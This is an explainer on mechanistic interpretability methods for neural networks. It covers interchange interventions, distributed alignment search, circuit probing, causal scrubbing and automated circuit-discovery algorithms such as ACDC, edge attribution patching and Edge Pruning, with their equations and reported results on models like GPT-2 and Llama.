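The natural hypothesis is that $h_1$ stores the first input and $h_2$ stores the second. We can test it with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, replacing the base value of $h_1$ with the source value. Both of the algorithm's inputs are now true, so it returns "true". The network's output is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, which counts as "false". No ordinary input produces this combination of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is why testing the network on all four inputs did not reveal the problem.

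There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. The algorithm outputs "false" after 24 of the swaps, and the network matches it every time. On the eight swaps where the algorithm outputs "true", the network matches it only twice. The IIA is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always output "false" would score 75%. An IIA means little without a useless hypothesis's score for comparison.

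The score also doesn't show how much the network would have to change to make the hypothesis true. Geiger and colleagues trained the network on a single swap, using the algorithm's answer as the target. The update changed each parameter by about 0.05 or less and raised the IIA to 100%.

### Learning where a variable is stored

In that example, the researcher had only two places to look. In a larger network, a variable may be spread over many neurons, each of which also helps to represent other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with another network that computes "and", whose hidden values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Swapping single neurons fails because each neuron contains some of both inputs. Once the researcher rotates the values back, each input has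 its own coordinate and every swap succeeds. The researcher had guessed the right algorithm but looked for its variables in the wrong place.

**Distributed alignment search** (DAS) learns the rotation. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are a layer's activations on the base and the source, DAS replaces $h_b$ with

$$R^\top\big[(I - P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big]$$

where $R$ is a rotation and $P$ keeps $k$ of the rotated coordinates. In other words, it rotates both vectors, copies $k$ coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The network's own weights do not change. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates.

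Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that takes four objects and decides whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$, which is true when both pairs match or neither does. The guessed algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. In the network's first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two equalities with an IIA of 100%. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%, so a researcher using that search alone would probably have rejected a correct hypothesis.

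They also tested an algorithm with only the left-hand equality, and it scored up to 99%. An interchange intervention tests only the variables in the hypothesis, so leaving one out doesn't necessarily lower the score. This helps a researcher who has guessed only part of an algorithm, but it also means a high score does not show that the guess is complete.

A description can also be wrong despite a perfect score. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They guessed that BERT stores whether the first word entails the second, and DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100%. But they could then split that subspace into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of about 97%. Swapping both words' identities also swaps the relation between them, so the original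 test could not distinguish storing the relation from storing the two identities. In the equality network, the same check failed to separate the objects, which suggests that the network does store the equality itself.

DAS can also find structure that training did not create. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because DAS then had so many random directions to search.

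### Guessing less than a whole algorithm

To calculate IIA, a researcher has to know what the answer should be after every swap. This is easy for logic and arithmetic but much harder for ordinary text, where the next word depends on grammar, facts, style and much else. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) therefore introduces a method that needs only one guessed variable. Another method needs only a list of behaviours the researcher expects after patching.

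| Method | What the researcher supplies | What the search returns |
|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction with DAS | An algorithm that gives the answer after any swap | A subspace for each variable |
| Circuit probing | One variable, with its value on each input | The neurons in one attention or MLP block that compute it |
| Desiderata-based masking | Pairs of prompts, with the answer expected after patching | A set of heads and MLPs |

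**Circuit probing** relies on the idea that if part of a network computes a variable, its outputs should fall into groups according to that variable's value. For example, if the variable is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the outputs should form a singular group and a plural group. The procedure is:

1. Choose an attention or MLP block and label each input with the variable's value.
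2. Put a mask over the block's neurons that can switch each one on or off, and freeze the weights.
3. Train the mask so that inputs with the same label give similar outputs, inputs with different labels give different outputs, and as few neurons as possible stay on.
4. Keep one output vector for each label, assign new inputs to whichever is nearest, and check how often the label is right.
5. Switch off the selected neurons in the full model and see how its behaviour changes.

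The loss in step 3 is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-d_{ij}/T}}{\sum_{j \ne i} e^{-d_{ij}/T}} + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_0$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between the block's outputs on inputs $i$ and $j$, $y_i$ is the label of input $i$, and $\lVert m \rVert_0$ counts the neurons that stay on. The constants $T$ and $\lambda$ control how sharply distance matters and how strongly the method favours small circuits.

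Lepori and colleagues first used circuit probing to test which of two algorithms a one-layer transformer had learned for computing $a^2 - b^2$ (modulo 113). The model could either square both numbers or multiply $a + b$ by $a - b$. In the attention block, circuit probing found $a^2$ and $-b^2$ with near-maximum accuracy but did not find $a + b$ or $a - b$. Ordinary probes, like the one Nanda and colleagues trained on Othello-GPT, gave the same result.

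Circuit probing was more informative when the guess was wrong. Another model learned $a^2 + b$, which does not require $b^2$. Ordinary probes still recovered $b^2$ with 100% accuracy, because it can be computed from $b$. Circuit probing reached 54.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, switching off the neurons it had selected for $b^2$ destroyed the model's performance, as it did for $a^2$. Someone who skipped step 4 and looked only at this effect would have concluded that the model uses $b^2$.

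The method also partly separated computations that share a block. One model had learned two tasks that both needed $a$ modulo 29. Task 1 also needed a remainder of $b$, and task 2 a remainder of $c$. Ablating the circuit for the shared variable reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 4%. Ablating the circuit for $b$ reduced accuracy on task 1 to 3.2% but left task 2 at 28.1%, and ablating the circuit for $c$ reduced accuracy on task 2 to 4.8% but left task 1 at 48%. Ablating the circuit for $b$ or $c$ therefore still did a lot of damage to the task that didn't need that variable.

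In GPT-2 small, Lepori and colleagues looked for the neurons that compute whether a subject is singular or plural, using phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". The clearest result came from ablating the circuit in layer 6's attention block, which made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", including after phrases with an extra distracting noun. Ablating the same number of random neurons from the rest of the block did not make it worse. They found no circuit for this task in the larger GPT-2 medium, but they did find one for matching "himself" and "themselves" to the right noun. With DAS, researchers can replace a variable's value with another, but they cannot yet do this with these circuits because nobody knows how several circuits within a block combine.

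Davies and colleagues introduced **desiderata-based component masking** in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023). A desideratum is a set of examples, each with an original prompt, an alternative prompt and a target answer. The method trains a mask to select model components whose activations, when patched from the alternative prompt into the original, make the model produce the target answer.

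The search was meant to find the components that look up a variable's value in a short arithmetic problem. Suppose the original prompt is "a = 3, b = 5, a + b =" (an invented example). If the alternative prompt sets a to 4, patching these components should change the answer from 8 to 9. If it instead replaces "+" with "−", patching them should leave the answer at 8, because the variables' values are the same. With both requirements, the search selected nine attention heads and one MLP. Without the second requirement, the guess was too coarse, and the search returned heads from a later stage of the computation. Patching these heads also changed the answer when the operation changed, probably because they carried the finished result.

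The mask can also select components that affect the answer only when they act together, which patching one component at a time can miss. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) points out this advantage and uses the method to study how models keep track of objects. The researcher needs to know which changes to the prompt should matter, but not what any component does.

### Causal scrubbing

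Interchange interventions usually test one variable at a time. A researcher with an account of a whole computation can test all of it at once with **causal scrubbing**, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022. The researcher makes every replacement that should be harmless if the account is right, then checks whether the model still performs well.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* gives an example hypothesis in which component A checks whether the first number in a list is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D checks whether either test passed, and component C and the third number are irrelevant. When the model processes (5, 6, 7), the researcher can therefore replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both lists. B's activation can come from any list whose second number is above 3, and C's can come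 from any list.

The full algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a reference input at random and start at the output.
2. For each upstream component that should matter, choose another random input on which its supposed value is the same.
3. For the upstream components that should not matter, choose one random input without any restriction.
4. Repeat the procedure for each component that should matter, using its newly chosen input as the reference, until reaching the model's inputs.
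5. Compute the output from this mixture of activations and compare it with the correct answer for the original reference input.

Averaging over many runs gives the scrubbed model's loss. To make the results easier to compare, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, convert this into a percentage:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

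$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. The result can be below 0% or above 100%, so it is not really the fraction of the model the researchers have explained.

The researchers tested the method on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Their first hypothesis was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while head 2.1 checks whether any opening parenthesis lacks a matching closing one later in the string. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the model's performance. They then added that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, which raised the figure to 93%. Leaving out this condition had lowered the score only slightly because most strings get the same result with or without it.

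The score fell as the hypothesis covered more of the circuit. Specifying where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information lowered it to 88%. Specifying how head 2.1 does its check lowered it to 77%, and a better description of what that head measures raised it to 84%. With both parts specified, the score was 72%, and the scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with almost 100% for the original and 61% after shuffling. A high score is therefore easier to get with a vague hypothesis, so two scores are comparable only if the hypotheses are about equally specific.

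### Repairing the account of induction heads

*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a longer series of repairs, on two heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. The researchers began with the standard account, in which the keys come from a previous-token head and the queries and values come straight from the token embeddings. Here 0% means replacing the heads' outputs with those from another text, and 100% means leaving them intact. The researchers scrubbed each input separately and then all three together:

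| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also include what first-layer heads add through their average attention to the current token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave the previous-token head and three heads that attend to repeated tokens unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
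| Treat those three heads as if they always attended to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

By scoring the parts separately, the researchers could see that the queries were the weakest part of the standard account, and most of the later changes improved them. In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the other three (for the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36). The errors compounded, so an account whose parts each looked fairly good explained only about a third of the heads' effect.

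The researchers preferred the last hypothesis to the one that scored 91%, which left four heads untouched and so explained little about what they contribute. The last hypothesis describes how three of those heads behave and scores only five percentage points lower.

These results broadly agree with those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who used path patching and also found that induction heads compare several tokens and use information that has passed through other first-layer heads.

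Redwood Research lists several kinds of error that scrubbing can miss. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which one a component detects. It also cannot test a replacement if no other input in the data has the required property. And it can overrate a hypothesis that omits components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative heads in the IOI circuit, because scrubbing them may improve performance.

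The researchers later disagreed about how useful the method had been. One of them, Buck Shlegeris, wrote that the low scores were part of why the team gave up interpretability, and that explanations score badly because they are unimpressive. Someone pointed out in reply that others had used the method successfully on very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic. In another comment, the team said its biggest regret was thinking it knew how to interpret the scores.

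### What a score of 70% can mean

IIA has the same problem. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a hypothesis that passes 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. We cannot tell from the score alone, because very different situations can produce it.

For example, the hypothesis could be exactly right for some inputs and useless for the rest. If a swap succeeds only when the hypothesis covers both inputs, a score of 70% means the hypothesis covers about 84% of inputs (0.84² ≈ 0.70). But if the task has only two possible answers, half of the other swaps might succeed by chance, and the same score would mean it covers only about 63%. The hypothesis could also be slightly wrong everywhere, or the network could give the predicted answer on most swaps for an unrelated reason, as with the "false"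 answers in the Boolean example.

Pîslar and colleagues studied whether different hypotheses are right for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used DAS to look for partial results in each layer. The model represented the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and only their total by layer 11. Between those layers, several hypotheses were partly accurate, and the partial sum that fit best was that of the first two numbers. The model seemed to have got further with some sums than with others at the same layer, so no single hypothesis could describe that layer for every input.

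Their solution is to combine several algorithms and assign each input to one of them. Inputs that none of them explains go to a trivial algorithm, whose only claim is that the network produces the right answer. Because this algorithm always passes but explains nothing, the researchers report both **faithfulness**, which here means IIA, and **strength**, the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial algorithm.

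To assign inputs to algorithms, the researchers draw a graph for each algorithm with one node per input. The weight of the edge between two inputs is the fraction of the two swaps between them that give the predicted answer (0, ½ or 1). The researchers choose a minimum average weight, such as 0.95. For each algorithm, they add the best-connected inputs one by one while the average stays above the minimum. They keep the algorithm that covers the most inputs, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.

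Combinations explained more inputs than single algorithms when the minimum faithfulness was between 0.9 and 1. The difference was clearest on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". At perfect faithfulness, a single hypothesis about layer 10 covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs. Combining "the layer stores X" with "the layer stores X after applying any *not* in front of it" covered 75%, and another combination covered 88%.

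When the researchers lowered the minimum to 0.8, every hypothesis covered all 64 inputs, so an IIA of 80% on this task could not distinguish between hypotheses that disagree about what the layer stores. The combined models avoid this problem, but the procedure assigns inputs according to which swaps worked, so it does not explain why the network would treat one input differently from another. Some combination is also likely to fit if there are enough algorithms to choose from.

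### Sorting inputs to find a missing variable

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for that explanation. They sort inputs into those that a hypothesis explains well and those that it does not, and then ask what distinguishes the two groups. The answer may be a variable missing from the hypothesis. There are four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, so that its mistakes do not look like failures of the hypothesis.
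2. Find a place in the network that partly matches the guessed variable, using DAS or ordinary patching.
3. Connect two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the predicted answer, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Finding the largest fully connected group is generally impractical, so the search builds outwards from the ten inputs with the most connections.
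4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the groups probably reflect a real difference between inputs.

They tested this on GPT-2 small after training it to evaluate the logical formula $o_5 = (o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$. Each input variable depends on whether two tokens in the prompt match and is true half the time. The model was right on 99.7% of test prompts, but it could have learned the equivalent formula $(o_1 \text{ or } o_3) \text{ and } (o_2 \text{ or } o_3)$ instead.

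Li and colleagues started with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer, $o_5$. DAS found $o_5$ at the end of the prompt, as expected, but also found a partial match, with an IIA of about 78%, at an earlier token in layer 7. Sorting the inputs produced two groups, one where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was always false and one where it was always true. Swaps worked well within each group but poorly between them.

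This happens because this part of the network stores only $o_3$. When "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false, the answer is $o_3$, so a record of $o_3$ looks like a record of the answer. A swap gives the wrong result only if $o_3$ is false in the source and "$o_1$ and $o_2$" differs between the two inputs. This has a probability of ½ × ⅜, or about 19%, which would give an IIA of 81%, close to the measured 78%. The score was middling because the hypothesis had merged two variables, and the groups showed which one was missing.

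The researchers added the missing variable, $o_4 = (o_1 \text{ and } o_2)$, and searched for it with DAS, which found a near-perfect match in layer 7 and a partial match at an earlier token in layer 5. They sorted the inputs again and found a group in which $o_1$ was always false, so they split $o_4$ into $o_1$ and $o_2$. This recovered the whole formula and showed that the model uses it rather than the equivalent one. They worked backwards from the output, as in the manual IOI trace, but drew each new hypothesis from the failed swaps.

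Li and colleagues describe this as recovering the hypothesis from scratch. Someone still had to recognise what the groups had in common, which was easier because the researchers had written the formula and could label every input with $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$. If they had not known the variables, they might have found the same groups but been unable to say what separated them.

Their other two experiments identified faults in hypotheses but did not fully fix them. In one, Gemma-2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by remembering the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed the swaps in both directions. Sorting the inputs showed that the hypothesis worked for the first three statements and the last one but not for the middle six, a pattern earlier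 researchers had found by inspecting each position. A classifier that used only the statement's position selected a group of inputs with an IIA of 90%. One that used the model's sparse autoencoder features reached 98%, so position was not the whole explanation.

The remaining experiment looked for the part of Llama 3.1 8B that stores the language spoken in a city, separately from its country, continent and time zone. The best subspace had an IIA of only 14.3%. Sorting produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no information about language could pass those tests. A group of well-explained inputs is good evidence for a hypothesis only if the variable takes different values within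 that group.

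## Searching without a hypothesis about components

A researcher with no guess about any component can still look for a circuit by cutting the connections between components, called edges, and seeing which cuts change the output. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Nobody can test every combination, so each search method uses a shortcut, which determines what the method can miss.

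### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, starts with the whole graph and removes whatever it can. The researcher supplies a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold $\tau$. The search then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Start at the output and take the edges into it one by one.
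3. For each edge, replace what it carries with the corrupted value and run the model on the clean prompts.
4. Remove the edge for good if
$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$
and otherwise restore it.
5. Move to the next component upstream and repeat, back to the input.

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of the graph so far, and $e$ is the edge being tested. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Removed edges stay removed, so every later test runs without them.

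Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The search kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

ACDC takes a forward pass to test each edge. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, ran ACDC on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small and counted between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour. The count can be lower than the number of edges because a component with no remaining outgoing edges can't affect the output, so its inputs don't need testing.

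### Estimating every effect at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these separate tests with an estimate. Their method, **edge attribution patching** (EAP), scores the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that input changes, and the difference in outputs gives the size of the change. Two forward passes provide all the outputs and one backward pass provides all the gradients, so every edge gets a score at once. The circuit consists of the $k$ edges with the largest scores, ignoring sign.

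The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two prompts. On the small docstring model, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually patching each edge ($R^2 = 0.27$). The estimates were typically about twice as large as the measured effects.

The estimate can also be far too small. If the loss is flat around the clean prompt but changes further away, the gradient is close to zero and an important edge gets almost no score. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient over $m$ points between the corrupted and clean prompts:

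$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. This version, EAP-IG, uses the integrated gradients technique that ACC++ applies to attention. Hanna and colleagues found that five points are enough, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP. It also works with KL divergence as the loss. Plain EAP doesn't, because the divergence between the model and itself on the clean prompt is zero, the lowest possible value, so every gradient there is zero too.

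### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, introduced, treats the search as a training problem. Every edge gets a mask $m_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and component $i$ computes

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j} m_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - m_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the upstream components (including the token embedding), $y_j$ is the current output of component $j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on the corrupted prompt. The model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's while a second term in the loss pushes masks towards zero. At the end, a cutoff such as 0.5 decides which edges remain. All the masks change together, so the value of one edge can depend on which others are present.

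Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of these methods on IOI, using one H100 GPU:

| Method | Passes through the model, per batch of examples | 200 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass for each edge tested | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run |
| EAP | Two forward, one backward | 21 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| EAP-IG | About five forward and five backward | Not timed | Not timed |
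| Edge Pruning | One forward and one backward per training step, plus a forward pass on the corrupted prompts | 46 minutes | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's running time barely rises because the number of training steps is fixed. Its circuits also reproduced the full model's output more closely than circuits of the same size from the other two methods.

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, using 32 GPUs. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". A circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79% of them correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. But the edges still came without descriptions, and Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of the circuit by hand.

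### When components duplicate or need each other

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out what these shortcuts miss. They describe three "gates" through which upstream components combine at a downstream one. In an AND gate, the downstream component needs all its inputs; in an OR gate, any one is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

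Their toy network has two heads, A and B, that feed a component C. Each head writes 1, except that B writes 1.5 in the ADDER gate, and removing a head replaces its output with 0. If $x$ is the sum of what the heads write, the outputs of C are:

| Gate | Formula for C | Both heads | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\max(0,\, x - 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
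| ADDER | $\max(0,\, x)$ | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Suppose ACDC reaches the OR gate and tests A first. The output stays at 1, so it removes A. When it then tests B, the output falls to 0, so it keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A. Edge Pruning also keeps only one head, because the second makes the circuit larger without improving the output. The initial values of the masks determine which one it keeps.

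EAP finds neither head. With both heads active, $x = 2$, and C's output stays at 1 if $x$ changes slightly. The gradient is zero, so both heads score zero even though removing them together destroys the output. Averaging gradients helps in this case. If both heads' outputs rise together from 0 to 1 in five equal steps, $x$ takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two values and 0 at the other three, so each head gets a score of size 0.4.

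All three methods find both heads in the AND and ADDER gates, but they all use noising. Heimersheim and Nanda showed that denoising has the opposite weakness. It finds both heads of an OR gate but can miss heads in an AND gate.

Chen and colleagues therefore run each search in both directions and combine the scores. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising to an OR gate, and one found by both to an ADDER gate. The classification works only if the two searches return about the same number of edges, because otherwise ADDER edges that the smaller search omits look like AND or OR edges.

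On IOI, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, such as S-Inhibition and Induction Heads that both feed a Name Mover. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several Induction Heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, so the combined search had found more of the duplicates. The combined search was also more consistent across random seeds, with pairs of 1,000-edge Edge Pruning circuits differing by about 90 fewer edges than with noising alone.

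Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits are about as faithful as the ordinary ones, so faithfulness, the usual test, gives no reason to prefer them. They also assume that C feeds the output directly. If there are more gates in between, the effect of removing one edge is harder to predict.

### Preventing backups from compensating

The Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit are a harder case than a simple OR gate because they become more active when the main heads fail. To find them, Wang and colleagues had to know which heads to remove first. In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues proposed a search that accounts for such interactions without needing to know which heads to remove.

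Their idea is to hold some downstream components, called witnesses, at their original values so that they can't compensate. For a set of components $M$ and a set of witnesses $W$, the effect is

$$Y\big(a,\, M(a),\, W(a)\big) - Y\big(a,\, M(a'),\, W(a)\big)$$

where $Y$ is the logit difference, $a$ the original prompt and $a'$ the contrasting one. In both terms the model runs on $a$ with the witnesses at their values from $a$, and only $M$ changes. Under ordinary patching, the Backup Name Movers had an effect of 0.74 and the main Name Movers only 0.14. When the researchers averaged over different choices of witnesses, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

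Calculating this for every possible set would take too long, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a program called JuntaLearner, which gives each head an adjustable score. It repeatedly draws sets of heads, favouring heads with high scores, and patches each set as a whole to measure the effect. It then raises the scores of heads in effective sets. The sets start large, so that a main head and its backup are often drawn together, and shrink as training continues.

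The number of passes depends on how long training runs, not on the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than separate patching.

The researchers compared rankings of heads on five tasks in three models. One score measured how much removing the top heads damaged the task, and another subtracted the damage to other tasks. Both scores gave more weight to small circuits. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 on the first score and 0.48 on the second. Patching one head at a time averaged 0.64 and 0.47, so accounting for interactions made little difference overall. Choosing settings separately for each task raised JuntaLearner's averages to 0.67 and 0.54, but the researchers used these same scores to choose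 them, which may exaggerate the improvement. JuntaLearner had a clearer advantage over the gradient estimates. The better version of EAP-IG averaged 0.51 and 0.29.

Most of the benefit seems to come from patching sets of heads. Training on shrinking sets worked better than training on single heads in all three models. Holding every eligible witness fixed lowered all the scores in GPT-2 small and Llama. This may be because sets containing both a main head and its backup already reveal their joint effect. In Qwen3-1.7B, holding witnesses fixed reduced the damage to other tasks but also made the circuits less faithful.

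### An agent that learns to prune

The searches so far start afresh for each behaviour. Khadka trained a reinforcement-learning agent on twelve behaviours (four versions each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion), then used it on seven others. EAP-IG first ranks the edges and passes the top 3,000 to the agent. At each step, the agent cuts 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cuts every remaining edge out of one component, or stops. Its reward is the change in

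$$\Phi = w\Big(1 - \frac{k}{K}\Big) - \lambda \max(0,\, \tau - f)$$

where $k$ of the $K$ candidate edges remain, $f$ is the circuit's faithfulness and $\tau$ here is a target for it. With $\lambda$ much larger than $w$, the agent gains by shrinking the circuit until faithfulness falls below the target. It receives each edge's EAP-IG score and information about where the edge is in the network, but nothing about what any component does.

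Without further training, the agent found circuits that scored 0.997 for faithfulness on a gendered pronoun task but 0.826 on a simple syllogism. On nine of ten behaviours, its circuits were at least as faithful as same-sized circuits made from the top EAP-IG edges. The agent had therefore learned something about edges that gradient scores undervalue.

The agent is still not the most practical search method. It needs about 2,500 forward passes for each new behaviour, fewer than ACDC, but ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours. For IOI, ACDC's circuit had 211 edges and the agent's had 1,123. Training the agent also took about 600,000 passes. The agent can't recover an edge that EAP-IG ranked outside the top 3,000, so Khadka excluded induction, for which a faithful circuit required about 16,000 candidate edges.

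### Adding a measured role

Zheng, He and colleagues, in *S^3martCirc*, classify components while the search is still running. Each attention head or neuron has three learned weights, for "unimportant", "passthrough" (it moves information with little change) and "functional" (it transforms information). The role depends on how much the component changes the similarities between tokens:

$$\mathrm{FI} = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{Sim}(X) - \mathrm{Sim}(Y) \rVert_F}{\lVert \mathrm{Sim}(X) \rVert_F}$$

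$X$ is the component's input, $Y$ is its output, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ gives the cosine similarity between each pair of tokens. Training alternates between steps that improve the circuit's output and steps that raise each selected component's functional weight in proportion to FI and its passthrough weight in proportion to 1/FI. The second kind of step favours "functional" when FI is above 1 and "passthrough" when it is below 1, with the strongest effect on components whose FI is far from 1.

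Zheng and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes acronyms. When they assigned roles to components while selecting them, removing the resulting circuit lowered accuracy by 97.5%. When they assigned roles only after selecting all the components, removing the circuit lowered accuracy by only 4.3%, so the roles seem to have guided the search. Removing a circuit found by activation patching lowered accuracy by 54.7%, but that circuit had about 35 components and the first circuit had about 60. This difference in size accounts for an unknown part of the difference in accuracy.

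The role is much vaguer than the labels in a manual trace. Zheng and colleagues class Name Movers as functional and S-Inhibition Heads as passthrough, but a researcher could not tell from these classes which input to follow next. The measure is also cruder for neurons than for heads, because a neuron produces a single number at each token and cosine similarity keeps only its sign.

### What the researcher still has to choose

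All these searches start after someone has chosen a task, examples of it, and a way to measure success. Most also need a contrasting prompt for each example. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP and EAP-IG both require a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, which is easy to write for sentences with names like "Mary" and "John" but harder for ordinary text.

These choices can exclude components as effectively as a wrong label. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference on IOI, ACDC missed the negative heads because removing them doesn't lower that measure. With KL divergence, ACDC found them only at very small thresholds. The replacement values also mattered when Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. ACDC did poorly with activations from corrupted prompts but recovered both circuits perfectly when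 it replaced activations with zeros.

### The assumption of one mechanism per task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG also assume the model handles every example in the same way, because they combine their measurements across all the examples and return one circuit. They therefore call these methods "hypothesis-driven". The hypothesis they mean is that a single mechanism performs the task, so a search can be hypothesis-driven in their sense and still be unguided by any hypothesis about what individual components do.

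To show the problem, they mixed two tasks in one dataset and ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. Each circuit contained the top 5% of edges:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
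| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is mostly the other two circuits put together, even though it looks like a good account of both tasks. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. The model has on the order of a million edges, so the 5% size limit allowed tens of thousands, enough for two mechanisms.

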